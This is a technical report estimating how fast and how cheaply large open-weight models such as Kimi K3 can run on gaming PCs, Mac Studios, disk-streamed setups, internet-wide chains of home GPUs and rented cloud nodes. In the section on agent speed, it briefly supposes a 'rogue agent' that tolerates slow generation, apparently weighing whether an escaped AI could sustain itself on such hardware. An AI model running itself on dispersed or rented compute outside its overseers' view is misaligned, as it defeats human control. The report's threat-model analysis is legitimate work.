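| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% |

Almost all of this change happened in November, when the 16 GB group shrank by more than nine percentage points. Valve's counting or its sample probably changed, since millions of gamers would not have switched to smaller cards in a month. HotHardware had already suspected a counting quirk behind July's high 16 GB figure. PC Gamer (2026) reported that Valve had fixed an error in how Steam read the memory of some cards and had changed which graphics chip it reports for PCs with more than one. On either count, only 2 to 5 per cent of gaming PCs have a 24 GB card, which could hold about 4 per cent of Kimi K3's smallest complete version.

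Most gaming PCs could not even store K3's 1,561 GB download. In the November survey, about half the PCs had more than 1 TB of disk space in total, but the most common amount of free space was between 100 and 249 GB. The most common amounts of system memory were 16 GB (41 per cent of PCs) and 32 GB (37 per cent), which are also far too small to hold the model.

Smaller models run well on desktop computers. Notebookcheck reports Meta's measurements for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. On NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, it generates 74.9 tokens a second, or 233.4 when paired with a small draft model.

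Most desktop computers that can hold much larger models use unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the GPU share. An ordinary PC has a small, fast pool on the graphics card and a larger, slower one for everything else.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | about 1,800 GB/s |
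| Mini PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 128 GB, unified | about 256 GB/s |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB, unified | 273 GB/s |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Max | up to 128 GB, unified | about 600 GB/s |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB, unified | 1,200 GB/s |

Only the M5 Ultra has enough memory for a compressed version of one of the largest models. Its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, also came with up to 512 GB. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* relays one user's results on the M3 Ultra, which ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at up to 17 tokens a second. That is a little under half the maximum of about 40 that the M3 Ultra's bandwidth of 819 GB a second would allow, since generating each token at 4 bits per parameter requires reading at least 20 GB from memory.

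DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suits these machines even better, because it uses only 16 billion parameters for each token it generates. At 3 bits each, its 552 billion main parameters would take about 207 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* used this model and GLM 5.3 Flash to fill the memory of a 256 GB machine that cost about $12,300.

### Keeping the experts in system memory

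A mixture-of-experts model can run on a PC whose GPU holds only a small part of it. The software puts the parts the model uses for every token in GPU memory and leaves the experts in system memory, which is slower but much cheaper. In each layer, the GPU compares the new token with the earlier text, and the router picks the experts. The GPU then sends the token's list of numbers to the main processor, which runs the chosen experts and returns the result.

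This works because the list takes up only about 14 KB for K3, while the experts that the router picks for one token take up about 26 GB. Copying those experts to the GPU instead would take longer than the arithmetic.

Llama.cpp and KTransformers are two widely used programs that can do this. Researchers at Tsinghua University helped to develop KTransformers, and in February 2025 its team published results for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1. The experts were held in 382 GB of system memory, and the GPU needed only 14 GB. The machine generated 8.7 tokens a second with one 32-core server processor and 11.3 with two. The team measured llama.cpp at 4.5 tokens a second on the same two processors.

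The speed limit described in the first section also applies here, with system memory as the bottleneck. R1's router picks experts totaling about 20 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 12 GB at this precision, and one of these processors can read about 307 GB a second from memory. That limits speed to about 25 tokens a second, and KTransformers reached about a third of that.

On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user asked how K3 would run on a workstation with 1 TB of system memory and two 32 GB graphics cards. Nobody had posted a measurement, but the speed can be estimated. The 861 GB version of K3 would fit. If it stores everything except the experts at about 8.5 bits, as the smallest version does, everything except the experts takes 61 GB, which almost fills the two cards. The experts take the other 800 GB. For each token, K3 uses 16 of every 896 experts, or about 14 GB.

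time in system memory = 14 GB ÷ 410 GB/s = 35 milliseconds

time on the graphics cards = 61 GB ÷ 1,800 GB/s = 34 milliseconds

The 410 GB a second is for a workstation processor with eight channels of fast DDR5 memory, and the second line is for two cards working one after the other. At a total of 69 milliseconds a token, the machine's theoretical maximum is about 14 tokens a second. KTransformers reached a third of its theoretical maximum with R1, and at that fraction this machine would write about 5 tokens a second. An ordinary desktop processor has only two memory channels, so it would be much slower even if its motherboard accepted a terabyte of memory, which consumer boards generally don't.

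K3 at its published precision needs about 1.45 TB of system memory for the experts and 114 GB of GPU memory. That calls for a server, though one with that much ordinary memory is still much easier to find than one with eight B300s.

### Reading the experts from a disk

A computer with too little system memory to hold a model can leave part of it on its solid-state disk. Llama.cpp does this by memory mapping, which lets the program read the model file as if it were already in memory. When the program reads a part that isn't there, the operating system fetches it from the disk and keeps a copy in spare memory until something else needs the space.

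Disks are much slower than memory. A good one reads about 7 GB a second, and Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* measured 11 GB a second on Apple's newest machine, about a hundredth of that machine's memory bandwidth. K3 reads about 137 GB per token, so with nothing cached, a 7 GB/s disk would take about 20 seconds per token.

Keeping the shared parts in memory removes most of this delay. They take 114 GB, and after that only the experts come from the disk, about 26 GB per token. The time then depends on how many of the chosen experts are already in memory:

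seconds per token ≥ share of expert reads that miss the memory × 26 GB ÷ disk speed

| Expert reads found in memory | Read from disk per token | Time per token at 7 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26 GB | 3.7 seconds |
| 50% | 13 GB | 1.9 seconds |
| 80% | 5.2 GB | 0.7 seconds |
| 95% | 1.3 GB | 0.2 seconds |

The router picks some experts more often than others, as qtum's counts showed, so a machine that keeps the most popular half in memory will find more than half its reads there. An agent that writes code all day probably also uses the same experts repeatedly. The gain is limited, because nearly all the work is still spread across the 93 per cent of experts that qtum kept after pruning.

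In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out, a user of Reddit's LocalLLaMA forum reported running a 212 GB version of it at about 2.1 tokens a second on a gaming PC with 96 GB of system memory and a fast disk. The graphics card was switched off.

MacStories also reports a run of K3 on a single M3 Ultra Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, at up to 3 tokens a second. The account is second-hand and does not include the precision used. Unsloth's smallest complete version of K3 is 594 GB, slightly more than the machine's memory can hold (Apple's 512 GB is about 550 GB in the units used for the model). If the operating system kept 30 GB for itself, about 14 per cent of that version's experts would have to stay on the disk. K3 needs about 9.5 GB of experts per token at this precision, so it would read about 1.3 GB of them from the disk. The M3 Ultra's disk reads about 6 GB a second, a little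 over half the speed of the new one, so this would take about 0.2 seconds. The rest of the work would take about 0.1 seconds, which gives about three tokens a second. This matches the reported speed, which is encouraging, but a pruned model or a different mixture of memory and disk could give the same result. If this is roughly how the run worked, it had the reduced quality of the 1-bit version.

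### Long prompts

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a computer generates text, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes a prompt. Desktop machines are often strong in only one of the two. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, Willison reports that the DGX Spark performs about 100 trillion operations a second and the M3 Ultra about 26 trillion, but the M3 Ultra has three times the memory bandwidth.

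A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 208 billion for K3. The M3 Ultra could therefore process at most 125 prompt tokens per second. A history of 100,000 tokens, which is normal for an agent halfway through a task, would take it more than 13 minutes. With R1, KTransformers processed 74 tokens per second on its two-processor machine, compared with 10 for llama.cpp. At 74 tokens per second, the same history would take about 22 minutes. A later version of KTransformers, which uses special matrix instructions in newer Intel processors, reached about 255 tokens per second.

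Reading a prompt with the experts on a disk is worse. A chunk of 2,000 tokens, like a large batch of users, needs nearly all the experts, so the program reads almost the whole model, 1,446 GB, for every chunk. At 7 GB a second, this takes three and a half minutes. A 100,000-token history in fifty chunks would take nearly three hours. Larger chunks would reduce the total disk time, because each chunk takes about the same time to load whatever its size, but then the processor's arithmetic becomes the limit again.

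*NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, from the company EXO Labs, describes a set-up in which a DGX Spark reads the prompt and a Mac Studio writes the answer. The Spark sends each layer's KV cache to the Mac while it works on the next layer, so the transfer adds little time. In a test with the small Llama 3.1 8B, an 8,192-token prompt and a 32-token answer, the pair took 2.3 seconds, according to Clark's *Import AI 432*. That was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. The larger models in this report would not fit in the Spark's 128 GB, so this set-up would not work for K3 without changes.

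In Apple's tests, as summarised in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026), the newer M5 Ultra produced the first token of an answer 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, thanks to new circuits for matrix arithmetic. If K3 gained as much, the 13 minutes would fall to about three.

If the machine keeps its KV cache between steps, it does most of this processing only once. At each later step, it has to read only the new text, such as the output of a command or a file the agent has just opened.

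### Splitting a model over several desktops

Two or more desktop computers can together hold a model that is too big for one, and there are two main ways to divide it. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers, and each token passes through the machines in turn. The machines exchange very little data, but for a single user only one works at a time, so text comes no faster than it would from one machine with enough memory. Tensor parallelism, the usual method within a data-centre node, splits each layer across the machines so that they all work at once. This can be faster, but the machines have to combine their results about twice per layer, and a slow enough connection cancels the speedup.

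RDMA over Thunderbolt 5, which Apple added to macOS in late 2025, made tensor parallelism practical on Macs. RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets one computer write directly into another's memory without going through the operating system's network software. According to Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, this cut the delay for one exchange from 300 microseconds to under 50. Apple publishes a free library, JACCL, that handles the exchanges for any program.

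In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) ran Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios. It wrote 5 tokens a second over an ordinary Thunderbolt connection and 25 with RDMA, a saving of 160 milliseconds per token. At Geerling's figures, two exchanges in each of K2's 61 layers would account for only about 30 of those milliseconds. The ordinary connection must therefore have lost time in other ways too, perhaps through extra exchanges or because the processor had to help copy the data.

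Geerling's cluster also had four machines, two with 512 GB of memory at $11,699 each and two with 256 GB at $8,099 each, for a total of just under $40,000. He reports that they run on less than 250 watts. The cluster is small and quiet for one that runs a model of that size. Machines connected over the internet would wait far longer for each exchange of data, so they would need other methods.

K3 as published would need four of the new 512 GB machines, which together would hold about 2,200 GB. Even with a perfect connection between them, they could generate at most 9 tokens a second in a pipeline or 35 with tensor parallelism. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 873 GB, would fit on two. These figures are calculated from the size of the weights and the memory bandwidth, and real speeds would be much lower.

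### Meta's claim about two Mac Studios

On 15 October 2026, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* that its new model, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, runs on two Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips. According to the post, two machines can hold the entire model because each gives its GPU up to 512 GB of memory. Meta says it tested the model on the desktop with real work, including fixing bugs in an iPhone app and editing video.

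The memory claim is correct if the model's precision is low enough. Voorhees reports that the 4-bit version needs 493 GB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter. That would almost fill one 512 GB machine and leave little room for the operating system and the KV cache, so the model needs two. An 8-bit version would take about 816 GB and should also fit on two, but a 16-bit version would not. Meta's post gives neither the precision nor the speed.

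The speed of over 36 tokens a second comes from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) and was for four machines, twice as many as in Meta's announcement. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) gives the exact figure as 36.73, with 8,192 tokens of context, and says that going from two machines to four made writing much faster and the wait for the first token much shorter. A buyer with two machines should expect noticeably less than 36 tokens a second.

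At 4.8 bits per weight, the model would read about 25 GB from memory per token. Memory bandwidth would then limit one M5 Ultra, or two in a pipeline, to generating at most 48 tokens a second. Four machines with tensor parallelism would have a limit of about 190 tokens a second, and their actual speed of 36.73 is about a fifth of that. They spend about 5 milliseconds per token reading weights and about 22 on everything else. vLLM and LMSYS found the same pattern with K3 on data-centre GPUs.

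Apple isn't an outside tester either, because it helped Meta adapt the model to its chips. No independent speed measurement of Muse Spark Open on Macs seems to have followed, perhaps partly because Apple only started taking orders for the 512 GB machine on 28 October. Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) quoted a wait of seven to eight weeks, so few outsiders could have tested Meta's exact set-up before December. Weinbach's run of a larger model on older machines makes Apple's figure believable, although Apple had lent him a machine earlier that year.

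Two 512 GB Mac Studios cost at least $44,598. Four with 256 GB have the same total memory for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), and they have twice as many chips. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, also notes that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB. For running this model, the main advantage of using two machines instead of four is having fewer cables.

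### What the memory shortage did to prices

These machines would have been much cheaper a year earlier. Memory chips have been scarce through 2026, largely because AI data centres have bought so many, and prices have risen most for machines that consist mostly of memory.

| Machine | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio Ultra, cheapest version | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| Mac Studio Ultra, 256 GB, 2 TB disk | $7,499 | $11,299 |
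| Mac Studio Ultra, 512 GB, 1 TB disk | $9,499 | $22,299 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, or a near-identical Dell | $3,999 | about $10,000 |

TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) reports that Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version of the M3 Ultra Mac Studio in March 2026 and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade. By May, Apple had stopped selling the 256 GB version too, so for some months nobody could buy a new Mac with more than 128 GB. When the 512 GB version returned in October, the upgrade from 96 GB cost $15,500, up from $4,000, or about $37 per gigabyte, up from under $10.

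Even buyers with enough money have to wait 13 to 15 weeks for a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware. УНІАН's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) reports that analysts at the financial company BNK expect memory prices to fall sharply in mid-2027. Earlier forecasts had the shortage lasting until at least 2028, and the memory maker SK hynix had mentioned 2030. Because the forecasts differ so much, it would be unwise to rely on cheap desktop memory before late 2027.

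### How fast an agent needs to be

People reading an answer as it appears are content with 5 or 10 tokens a second. An agent mostly reads, and much of what it writes goes to tools instead of a person. In each step of NVIDIA's agent workload, described above, the model reads 6,400 new tokens, on top of 57,600 cached ones, and writes 400. Tom's Hardware notes that the AgentPerf-Local benchmark, which replays recorded agent work, also consists mostly of reading prompts.

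A coding task of fifty such steps would read 320,000 new tokens and write 20,000. A company that charges by the token would count every step's whole input, which brings the total to 3.2 million tokens. The fifty steps are an assumption made to allow a comparison, and real tasks vary greatly.

| Set-up | Tokens written per second | Time to write 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 16 GB300 GPUs, shared by 24 users | 58 | 6 minutes |
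| Muse Spark Open, four M5 Ultras | 37 | 9 minutes |
| Kimi K2, four M3 Ultras | 25 | 13 minutes |
| GLM-5.2, one M3 Ultra | 17 | 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, two server processors and a GPU | 11 | 30 minutes |
| Kimi K3, one M3 Ultra | 3 | nearly 2 hours |
| Kimi K3, experts on a 7 GB/s disk, none cached (calculated) | 0.27 | 21 hours |

Reading adds a lot of time to the slower rows. The R1 machine would need 72 minutes to read 320,000 tokens at 74 a second, more than twice its writing time. The M3 Ultra running K3 would need at least 43 minutes more. The streamed version is far too slow for this kind of work, because each step would require loading nearly the whole model from disk at least once just to read the new text.

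Models that reason at length before acting can easily write ten times as much. The same task would then take about an hour and a half on the four M5 Ultras and 19 hours on the single M3 Ultra with K3. A rogue agent could tolerate delays that a human user would not, because nobody is waiting for it to finish. At 3 tokens a second it would still write about 260,000 tokens a day, or nearly 200,000 words. But a task of several hundred steps would take days, and in that time web sessions expire and other people change the files and systems the agent is working on. To finish ordinary coding tasks within a day, an agent seems to need to write at least 10 or so tokens a second and read a few hundred.

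A single desktop also serves about one agent at a time. The sixteen GB300 GPUs in the first row generate about 1,400 tokens a second across 24 users, over 450 times the rate of the one Mac running K3.

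## Could many ordinary machines run one model together over the internet?

Apple's RDMA cut the delay between two Macs on one desk to under 50 microseconds. Between homes in different cities, a message takes tens of milliseconds, several hundred times as long. But the internet connects millions of gaming PCs, and enough of them together could hold any open-weight model. Since 2022, researchers and hobbyists have built systems that split a model across computers connected over the internet. The speed of these systems depends mainly on how many times data has to cross the network for each token.

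### Why only a chain of layers tolerates the delay

In a layer-wise split, or pipeline parallelism, each token passes through the machines in turn. The last machine returns the finished token to the first, so a chain of six machines needs six crossings of the internet per token. Each crossing carries about 14 KB for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits a second, at which 14 KB takes 2 milliseconds to send. Nearly all the waiting therefore comes from network latency.

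Splitting each layer across machines, called tensor parallelism, requires about two exchanges per layer among all the machines, or 186 per token for K3. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take at least 9 seconds per token, even with only two machines, while a chain of six would need 0.3 seconds. Tensor parallelism works well over short cables. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports 27 tokens a second from four networked desktop units.

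Even a short chain of machines can spend most of its time sending data over the internet. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a 30-billion-parameter model over three gaming cards and ran 32 requests at once. Network transfers took 18 per cent of the time inside a data centre and 57 per cent when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

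### An estimate for Kimi K3

Nobody seems to have published a run of K3 over the internet, so the figures here are estimates. K3's weights take 1,561 GB, which would fill about 65 graphics cards of 24 GB each and leave no room for the KV cache. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds:

time per token = 65 hops × 0.05 s = 3.25 seconds

Reading the weights from GPU memory adds only about a tenth of a second. At this speed, K3 would need 18 hours to write the 20,000 tokens of the coding task in the previous section. A single PC that streams the experts from its disk would need about 21 hours.

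The chain also stops whenever one machine is missing. If each is available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

chance that all 65 are up = 0.99^65 = 52%

Sixty-five machines is an optimistic estimate because an average K3 layer takes about 17 GB, so a 24 GB card can hold only one whole layer. The table shows how the estimate changes with the size of the model and the cards. The drafting column assumes that K3 accepts 4.7 tokens per trip, the figure vLLM measured on code.

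| Version of K3 and cards | Machines | Seconds per trip | Tokens per second, plain | With drafting | All machines up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, 24 GB cards, weights alone | 65 | 3.25 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 52% |
| As published, 24 GB cards, one whole layer each | 93 | 4.65 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 39% |
| Smallest 1-bit version (594 GB), 24 GB cards | 31 | 1.55 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 73% |
| As published, 96 GB workstation cards | 19 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 83% |

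If the machines were in the same region, with a delay of 10 milliseconds per hop, every speed in the table would be about five times as high, as long as computing time remained negligible.

### Spare copies

Keeping a second copy of every part removes most of the availability problem, but takes 130 machines instead of 65. A part is then missing only when both of its machines are down, which happens 0.01 per cent of the time, and the chance of a complete chain rises from 52 to 99.3 per cent. Home computers are probably available much less than 99 per cent of the time, since people switch them off. At 95 per cent availability, a single chain would be complete only 3.6 per cent of the time, and two copies would raise that to only 85 per cent. The real figures would be worse, because these calculations assume that machines go offline independently, and people in one region tend to switch off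 their computers at the same hours.

When a machine drops out, its replacement doesn't have the KV cache it had built up. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, solved this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it had sent to each machine, so that a replacement could rebuild the cache. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, writing 1,024 tokens, with one transfer in a thousand failing. Their method wrote 7.8 tokens a second, compared with 0.5 when restarting after each failure. Without failures, the restarting method was faster, at 15.5 tokens a second against 10.7.

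Recovery takes longer when an agent has a long history. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the replacement machine would have to receive 1.4 GB, which takes about three minutes at 60 megabits a second. The user's computer would also have to store about 93 GB to cover all 65 machines. If each machine dropped out once a day, the chain would lose one every 22 minutes and spend around a seventh of its time recovering.

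### Several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding is worth more over the internet than in a data centre, because every accepted guess saves a trip round the chain. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give the time to write k tokens on N machines, with t₀ for computing and t₁ for the delay of one link:

without drafting: k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

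with drafting: k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

They report speeds up to 2.6 times as high, but only for models with 8 billion parameters, on data-centre GPUs with fast links between them. The gains held for up to eight machines. Part of the improvement comes from looser checks on guesses that their method rates as unimportant, so the text can differ from what the large model would have written alone.

The controlling computer can save more time by sending the next batch of guesses before the answer to the first one returns. Many batches then travel along the chain at once. When the model rejects a guess, everything sent after it is wasted, and the next correct token has to wait for a full trip. This gives a rough limit:

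tokens per second for one user ≤ tokens accepted between two mistakes ÷ seconds per trip

K3's draft model proposes seven tokens at a time, and an average of 4.7 accepted tokens per round corresponds to each guess being right about 84 per cent of the time. If that rate held for guesses further ahead, the model would accept about six tokens between mistakes, and a chain of 65 machines would generate just under 2 tokens a second. An agent seems to need 10 tokens a second for ordinary coding tasks. To reach that speed, each trip through the chain would have to take 0.6 seconds or less, which allows 12 machines at 50 milliseconds per hop. Each machine would need about 130 GB of GPU memory for the published weights, far more than any gaming card has.

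### Many requests at once

While one token travels along a chain of 65 machines, 64 of them are idle. They can process other requests in the meantime, which raises the total output but doesn't make any single request faster. In one test by Borzunov and colleagues, ten RTX 3090 cards ran BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, over a simulated network. A single user got 1.65 tokens a second. With ten users, each got 1.17, or 11.7 in total.

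BloomBee, a system built by Chen and colleagues, divides each batch of requests into smaller groups so that a GPU can work on one group while the results for another are in transit. It also compresses the results before sending them. Over links of 20 megabits a second, BloomBee generated a total of 67 tokens a second for 32 requests on the 30-billion-parameter model, or about 2 tokens a second per request.

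Drafting is hard to combine with batching on slow links. For 32 requests with several guesses each, the machines have to send the intermediate results of every guess, including those the model will reject. BloomBee discards unlikely guesses before they cross the network, but it used drafting only in tests with data-centre links of 45 gigabits a second. At 500 megabits a second and below, it switched drafting off because drafting slowed the system down.

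For K3, the 60-megabit upload would limit a chain to about 520 tokens a second in total, but memory would run out well before that. A 24 GB card holding one layer of K3 has about 7 GB left, enough for the histories of perhaps a dozen agents at 100,000 tokens each. With drafting, 93 such cards would produce about 12 tokens a second in total, compared with up to 2,000 for one node of eight MI355Xs. Moving the histories to ordinary system memory would make room for more agents. BloomBee does this, and in one test it let the 30-billion-parameter model run on two cards instead of three. At 20 megabits a second, total output rose by 22 per cent because the chain was one machine shorter.

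### Petals, 2022 to 2024

The best-known attempt was Petals, which let volunteers each host a few layers of a large model. According to *Petals* (2022), the user's program found a chain of servers that together held all the layers, and each server kept the cache for its own layers.

Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America, with ordinary graphics cards such as the RTX 3060 and 2080 Ti, and generated 0.83 tokens a second. A single GPU fetching the layers one by one from system memory could have generated at most 0.18. Three A100s, an older data-centre GPU, reached 1.71 tokens a second on a fast simulated network and 1.23 when the round-trip delay rose to 100 milliseconds. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth had almost no effect on speed.

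The Petals code was last changed on 7 September 2024, according to a May 2026 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the copy of its page kept by Ecosyste.ms, the project asks people to share their GPUs and uses Llama 3.1 405B as its hosting example. The code is still available, and BloomBee extends it, but development of Petals stopped just before mixture-of-experts models came to lead the open-weight rankings.

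### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Most recent research has used models that would fit on one or two good graphics cards. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on seven gaming cards in several data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. Parallax puts as many layers as possible on each card, because each extra machine in the chain delays every token, and uses any remaining cards for further copies of the model so that it can serve more users. When a machine joins, Parallax gives it the layers with the least capacity. When one leaves, Parallax reassigns layers only if the remaining machines no longer hold the whole model or the load is too uneven. In the test where Parallax gained most, it completed 0.40 requests a second, 3.6 times as many as HexGen, an earlier system.

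The developer leyten, in *Shard*, reports much the largest run, from June 2026. It split GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, over six workstation cards of 96 GB in different parts of the United States. A seventh machine ran a small draft model, and the round-trip delays between machines were 22 to 75 milliseconds. leyten lists the speed after each improvement:

| Step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
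| One token per trip | 1.9 |
| A small model drafts several tokens | 2.0 |
| The last machine answers the first directly | 2.9 |
| Many batches of guesses travel at once | 16.6 |
| Faster draft model | about 30 |

Drafting alone barely helped, and most of the gain came from sending many batches at once. Shard also ran gpt-oss-120B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, on three RTX 4090s in different states. Moving the controlling computer closer to the others cut the trip from 174 to 102 milliseconds and raised the speed from 28.8 to about 40 tokens a second. That works out to about four or five accepted tokens per trip, which agrees with the limit above.

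These are the developer's own measurements, though leyten published records of both runs. Shard's plans still list fault tolerance as unfinished, so the speeds apply only while every machine stays connected. For comparison, LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports more than 500 tokens a second for one request to the same model on one server with eight B300s, about 17 times as fast.

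| System | Model | Machines and links | One user, tokens/s | All users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176B | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | not given |
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176B | 10 RTX 3090s, simulated delay under 5 ms | 1.65 alone, 1.17 with ten users | 11.7 tokens/s |
| Parallax, 2025 | Qwen3, 32B | 7 gaming cards, 10 ms | not given | 0.40 requests/s |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA, 30B | 3 RTX 5090s, simulated 20 Mbit/s | about 2 | 67 tokens/s |
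| Shard, 2026 | GLM-5.2, 744B | 6 workstation cards, 22–75 ms | about 30 | not given |
| Shard, 2026 | gpt-oss, 120B | 3 RTX 4090s, 102 ms per trip | about 40 | not given |

*Mesh LLM*, a program from the payments company Block, avoids long chains. It splits a model by layers only between machines with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds or less. For mixture-of-experts models, it gives every machine a complete copy of the shared parts, the most important experts and a share of the remaining experts. Each machine answers requests alone, with no network traffic while it writes. This method would not work for K3 on gaming PCs, because the shared parts take 114 GB as published and about 61 GB in the smallest version. Each machine would also run K3 without most of its experts, and the only published pruning test removed just 7 per cent of them.

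### Getting the weights to each machine

When a model is split by layer, each machine needs only its own layers. Chen and colleagues report that home connections run at 20 to 500 megabits a second.

| Connection | 24 GB, one machine's part | All 1,561 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | 2.7 hours | 7.2 days |
| 60 Mbit/s | 53 minutes | 2.4 days |
| 500 Mbit/s | 6 minutes | 7 hours |

If all 65 machines download their parts from Hugging Face at the same time, the chain could be ready within a few hours, depending on the slowest connection. Sending the whole model from one home at 60 megabits a second would take at least 2.4 days. Keeping a second copy of every part ready doubles the total to 3.1 TB, but without it, a replacement machine would have to download its 24 GB first, which could stop the chain for an hour. Each new model requires another full download.

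Running the model uses much less data than distributing it. A coding task that reads 320,000 new tokens and writes 20,000 would send about 5 GB through each machine.

### Work that can wait

A chain of machines reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer, because each machine can send thousands of prompt tokens in a single stream without waiting for a reply. At 60 megabits a second, the 65-machine chain would take about 13 minutes to read the coding task's 320,000 tokens, including the delay at each of the fifty steps. A single M3 Ultra would take at least 43 minutes. The chain would then take about four hours to write the 20,000 tokens with drafting, if no machine dropped out. GLM-5.2 on Shard's six workstation cards would write them in 11 minutes.

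Chen and colleagues aim their system at offline jobs, such as processing large sets of documents, writing reports and captioning photos. An agent could also use a slow chain to summarise or classify thousands of files, because the files don't depend on one another and the chain can process many at once. The fifty steps of a coding task have to run in order, because each starts from the result of the one before, so spare capacity in the chain doesn't make them faster.

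## What would it cost to rent the hardware?

A rented node avoids the delays of a chain of home computers because all eight GPUs are in one server. In late 2026, a node that can hold Kimi K3 costs about $75 to $150 an hour, depending on the provider. Providers include general-purpose clouds such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, specialist clouds such as CoreWeave that mostly rent out GPUs, and marketplaces such as Vast.ai that connect renters with people and companies that own spare machines.

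### Hourly prices

An on-demand renter pays by the hour and can stop at any time. A reserved node costs less, but the renter pays in advance for a fixed period. Spot nodes are the cheapest, but the provider can take them back when it needs them. That is a serious drawback with K3, which can take hours to download again and tens of minutes to start.

The table gives prices in dollars per hour for a whole node. CoreWeave's prices are the ones it publishes. AWS's prices for reserved nodes come from its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and its on-demand prices come from CloudOptimo's *p6 b200.48xlarge vs p6 b300.48xlarge*. The last column is eight times the median on-demand price per GPU for November 2026 in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

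| Eight GPUs | AWS, reserved | AWS, on demand | CoreWeave, on demand | CoreWeave, spot | Median of many providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 48–55 | not found | 65 | 24 | 37 |
| B200 | 99 | 114 | 115 | 40 | 64 |
| B300 | 112 | 142 | 150 | 43 | 75 |

AWS planned to update its reserved prices in October 2026, so they may have changed since. The median is much lower than the big companies' prices because prices vary widely between providers. Sarı found H200s for between $2.09 an hour per GPU at Beam, a small provider, and $13.78 at Azure, though the machines were not identical.

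None of these sources gives a price for AMD's MI355X. Sarı tracks only the older MI300X, which rents for a median of $2.92 per GPU per hour. Sixteen of those would have enough memory for K3 and cost about $47 an hour, but Sarı could not confirm that any were in stock.

### Prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026

Renting got cheaper during 2025. AWS cut its on-demand prices for H100 nodes by up to 45 per cent in June, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). The average H100 price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $3.60 an hour in early 2025 to $2.81 in December.

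Rental prices began rising in 2026. In January, AWS raised the price of one type of reserved H200 node from $36.18 to $41.61 an hour, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The same node now costs $54.92 in the United States, 52 per cent more than before the January rise. CoreWeave's price for eight B200s rose more steeply, from $68.80 an hour in an older price list, *Instance Pricing*, to $115.04 now. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, gives $68.80 as a 2026 price, so the whole increase probably came within the year.

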